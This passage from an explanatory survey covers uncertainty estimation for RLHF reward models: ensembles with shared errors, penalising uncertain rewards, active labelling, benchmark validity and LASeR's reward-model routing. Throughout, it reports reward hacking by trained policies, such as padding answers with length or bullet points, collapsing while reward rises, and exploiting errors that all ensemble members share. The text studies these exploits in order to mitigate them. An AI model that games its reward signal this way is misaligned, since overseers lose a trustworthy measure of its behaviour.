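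Accuracy is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. One calibration measure is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A second checks the upper and lower bounds, but penalises them only when the observed frequency falls outside. A model whose bounds were always 0 and 1 would pass this check perfectly and be useless, so the ranking rule rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

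$$\text{score}=\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are how many of each were confident. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident on 40 of those and on 4 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.37. A model that gets 60 right and is confident on the same proportions of its correct and wrong predictions scores 0.29. Without the 0.2 terms, both would score 0.30 despite their different accuracy.

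The Bayesian final layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on the smallest dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that leave the language model fixed did much better with Skywork than with plain Qwen3. With plain Qwen3, the adapter and dropout methods beat them. Gains diminished as the models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.10 for the probabilities and 0.04 for the bounds.

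Skywork's advantage may come largely from data, since its 26 million comparisons are about 400 times the number in the smallest dataset. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so it measures how trustworthy the intervals are only on a fixed set of answers, and a policy in training soon produces answers unlike any in that set.

### When all members make the same mistake

Suppose five reward models learned from the same comparisons of walking robots. In those clips, robots with longer strides usually won, no robot leaned sideways and none hopped. The last column shows the score the designer would give:

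| Clip | Five models' rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Hopping | −0.4, 0.2, 1.8, 1.9, 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.23 | −0.03 | 0.0 |
| Long strides, leaning at 30 degrees | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 0.2 |

Hopping has a higher mean score than the steady walk. Subtracting the standard deviation corrects this ranking, because the five models' scores vary more for hopping. It doesn't correct the leaning robot's score, which is too high by about the same amount in all five models.

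Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each model's error into a part that all members share, with variance $V_s$, and a part of its own, with variance $V_o$. For $K$ members,

$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=V_s+\frac{V_o}{K},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{K-1}{K}V_o$$

Disagreement among ensemble members doesn't reflect the error they share, and averaging doesn't reduce it. If the shared and individual errors have equal variance, the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five members then reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones would, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to averaging 1.98. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error, so finding it requires outside evidence, such as the judgment of a person watching the clip.

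Eisenstein and colleagues showed that shared errors among reward models come from shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. At the largest model size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on one summarisation task, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when one reward model picked the best of several new answers, models from other pretraining runs gave that answer a much lower score than the first model did, while models from the same run also scored it too high.

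Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from one run, and both beat single models. Even with ensembles, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but that errors the members share remain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems with several other models as judges. Late in training, the judges' combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

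### Lowering uncertain rewards

The simplest use of the intervals is to penalise uncertain behaviour during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that subtracting the standard deviation of the ensemble's rewards from their mean generally worked better than using the lowest member's reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's value both when ensemble members disagree and when three simulated annotators do. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) sets the reward to zero when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold. This discourages uncertain behaviour only if ordinary rewards are positive. If most were negative, a reward of zero would steer the policy towards the inputs the rule is meant to avoid.

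*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to simulated robots. Its reward model predicts a range of rewards, which is wider for behaviour that people rarely compared, and the policy maximises the average predicted reward over the worst outcomes. The direct route to the robots' target crossed a risky region where random noise disturbed their movements.

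| | Ant, standard method | Ant, uncertainty-aware | Swimmer, standard method | Swimmer, uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1,815 | −1,896 | −2,822 | −2,913 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −3,092 | −2,215 | −4,513 | −3,498 |
| Steps in the risky region | 58 | 22 | 333 | 114 |

Caution reduced the average return by 3–4% but made the worst attempts much better. An ensemble of five reward models with a cautious policy did less well on Ant, where it scored −2,592 on the worst attempts and spent 51 steps in the risky region. However, the experiment favours the method because its design makes uncertainty coincide with danger. Noise made the recordings from the risky region more varied, so each appeared in fewer comparisons. On a task where the best behaviour is also the rarest, the same caution would steer the policy away from it.

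As an alternative to pessimism, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to spread its choices across actions that are good under different plausible rewards. With an ensemble of noisy judges for mathematics problems, this was more robust than the pessimistic methods of taking the minimum or subtracting the standard deviation.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

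Uncertainty can also guide which comparisons people label next. In the example with length and politeness, 12 more comparisons that differ in politeness would reduce the uncertainty about politeness from 0.5 to 0.25, while 12 more that differ in length would reduce the uncertainty about length only from 0.100 to 0.094.

The gain depends on whether the estimated uncertainty is related to actual errors. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested this on language reward models in 2022. Afrin and Shihab report that, in that test, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the error. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support that explanation.

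### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

A developer with several reward models must also decide which one to train a policy against. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model with the highest benchmark accuracy is a good choice for two uses.

In the first, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87. In the second, Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The benchmark roughly identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts, even if it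 had one of the highest benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a striking case with two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but only one of them trained a policy that kept improving:

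| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the three benchmarks | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% |
| Correct choices with a faulty explanation | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |
| Policy trained against it | Kept improving | Collapsed, although its reward kept rising |

For example, a reward model may score a kind answer above a cold one because the kind one has bullet points. The benchmark counts this as correct, but a policy can then earn reward by adding bullet points. Two models are too few to establish this as the cause. But Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give sound explanations, and these produced better policies than reward models trained only to choose correctly.

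Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between rewards. If one model scores two answers 0 and 1 and another scores them 0.50 and 0.51, both rank the answers in the same order, but the second provides a much weaker training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers a policy currently produces. Because the spread of these rewards depends on the policy, the best reward model for one starting policy may not be the best for another.

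*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse performance by the policies trained against them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a higher score didn't necessarily produce a better chatbot, and that how easily the model could be exploited mattered more. Policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model gained reward by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept lengths much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 between its benchmark and the results of PPO training, though this was higher than for the two benchmarks it was compared with. The published correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the ranking covered only six reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.37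 could easily be due to chance.

### LASeR: switching between reward models during training

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit algorithm to choose one of four reward models for each batch of prompts. The language model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model ranks them, and the language model learns from the ranking. The bandit, LinUCB, predicts each reward model's payoff from the embeddings of the prompts and adds a margin for uncertainty, so it can learn to use one reward model for mathematics and another for stories.

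This differs from ORSO, where every candidate trains its own policy. In LASeR, one policy learns from all four reward models in turn, so the result is a policy shaped by a mixture of them and not a verdict on which is best. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on three reasoning tests:

| How the reward came about | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reward model, average of the four | 73.62% |
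| The one with the highest benchmark score | 74.87% |
| Average of all four models' scores | 73.65% |
| Pairs on which the four models agreed most | 75.41% |
| A random model for each batch | 74.74% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

Random switching gained 1.1 points over the average single model, and the bandit added another 1.6. Training with LASeR also took half as long as training on the average of all four scores, because only one reward model had to score each answer.

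LASeR's main weakness is its bandit's payoff. ORSO selects candidates by task score, but LASeR has no such score during training, so it uses the negative training loss. The loss is low when the language model clearly separates preferred answers from rejected ones. A reward model that always preferred the longer answer would be easy to learn from, so it could get a high payoff without improving the answers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that results may suffer if all available reward models are weak or biased.

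Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, argue that LASeR explores too little and starts with no information about the reward models. Their system first learns from labelled comparisons which reward model tends to be right on which kind of question. Then, for each pair of answers during training, it samples a payoff for each reward model from a posterior and uses the reward model with the highest sample. They report better results than LASeR on reasoning and instruction following.

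### What carries over to reward code

A reward function written as code returns one number with no uncertainty interval. The faulty orientation reward with the misread quaternion gives 0.37 at the target every time, and the mistake can't be detected from that number alone. Measuring disagreement requires comparing several candidates. Yang and colleagues compare the text of the candidates' components, but comparing the rewards that candidates give to the same recorded behaviour would be closer to what an ensemble does.

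Since candidates use different scales, the simplest way to compare them is a vote. If eight of 16 candidates rank a leaning robot above a slow, upright one and eight do the opposite, a designer's judgement of that pair counts against half of them. If all 16 agree, the vote gives no reason to ask the designer, even though they may all be wrong. Candidates from one language model may share errors, as reward models from one pretraining run do. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 16 candidates would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

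Lowering the reward wherever candidates disagree is riskier when the candidates are written as code, because harmless differences such as potential-based shaping would also lower the reward. A designer would first have to remove the shaping, for example with EPIC's canonical form, and would lose the guidance that shaping gives during training.

Retraining a learned reward model on new comparisons may improve it on inputs that nobody labelled. For reward functions written as code, new comparisons can help a designer choose between candidates or adjust the weights, but they can't add a component that every candidate lacks.
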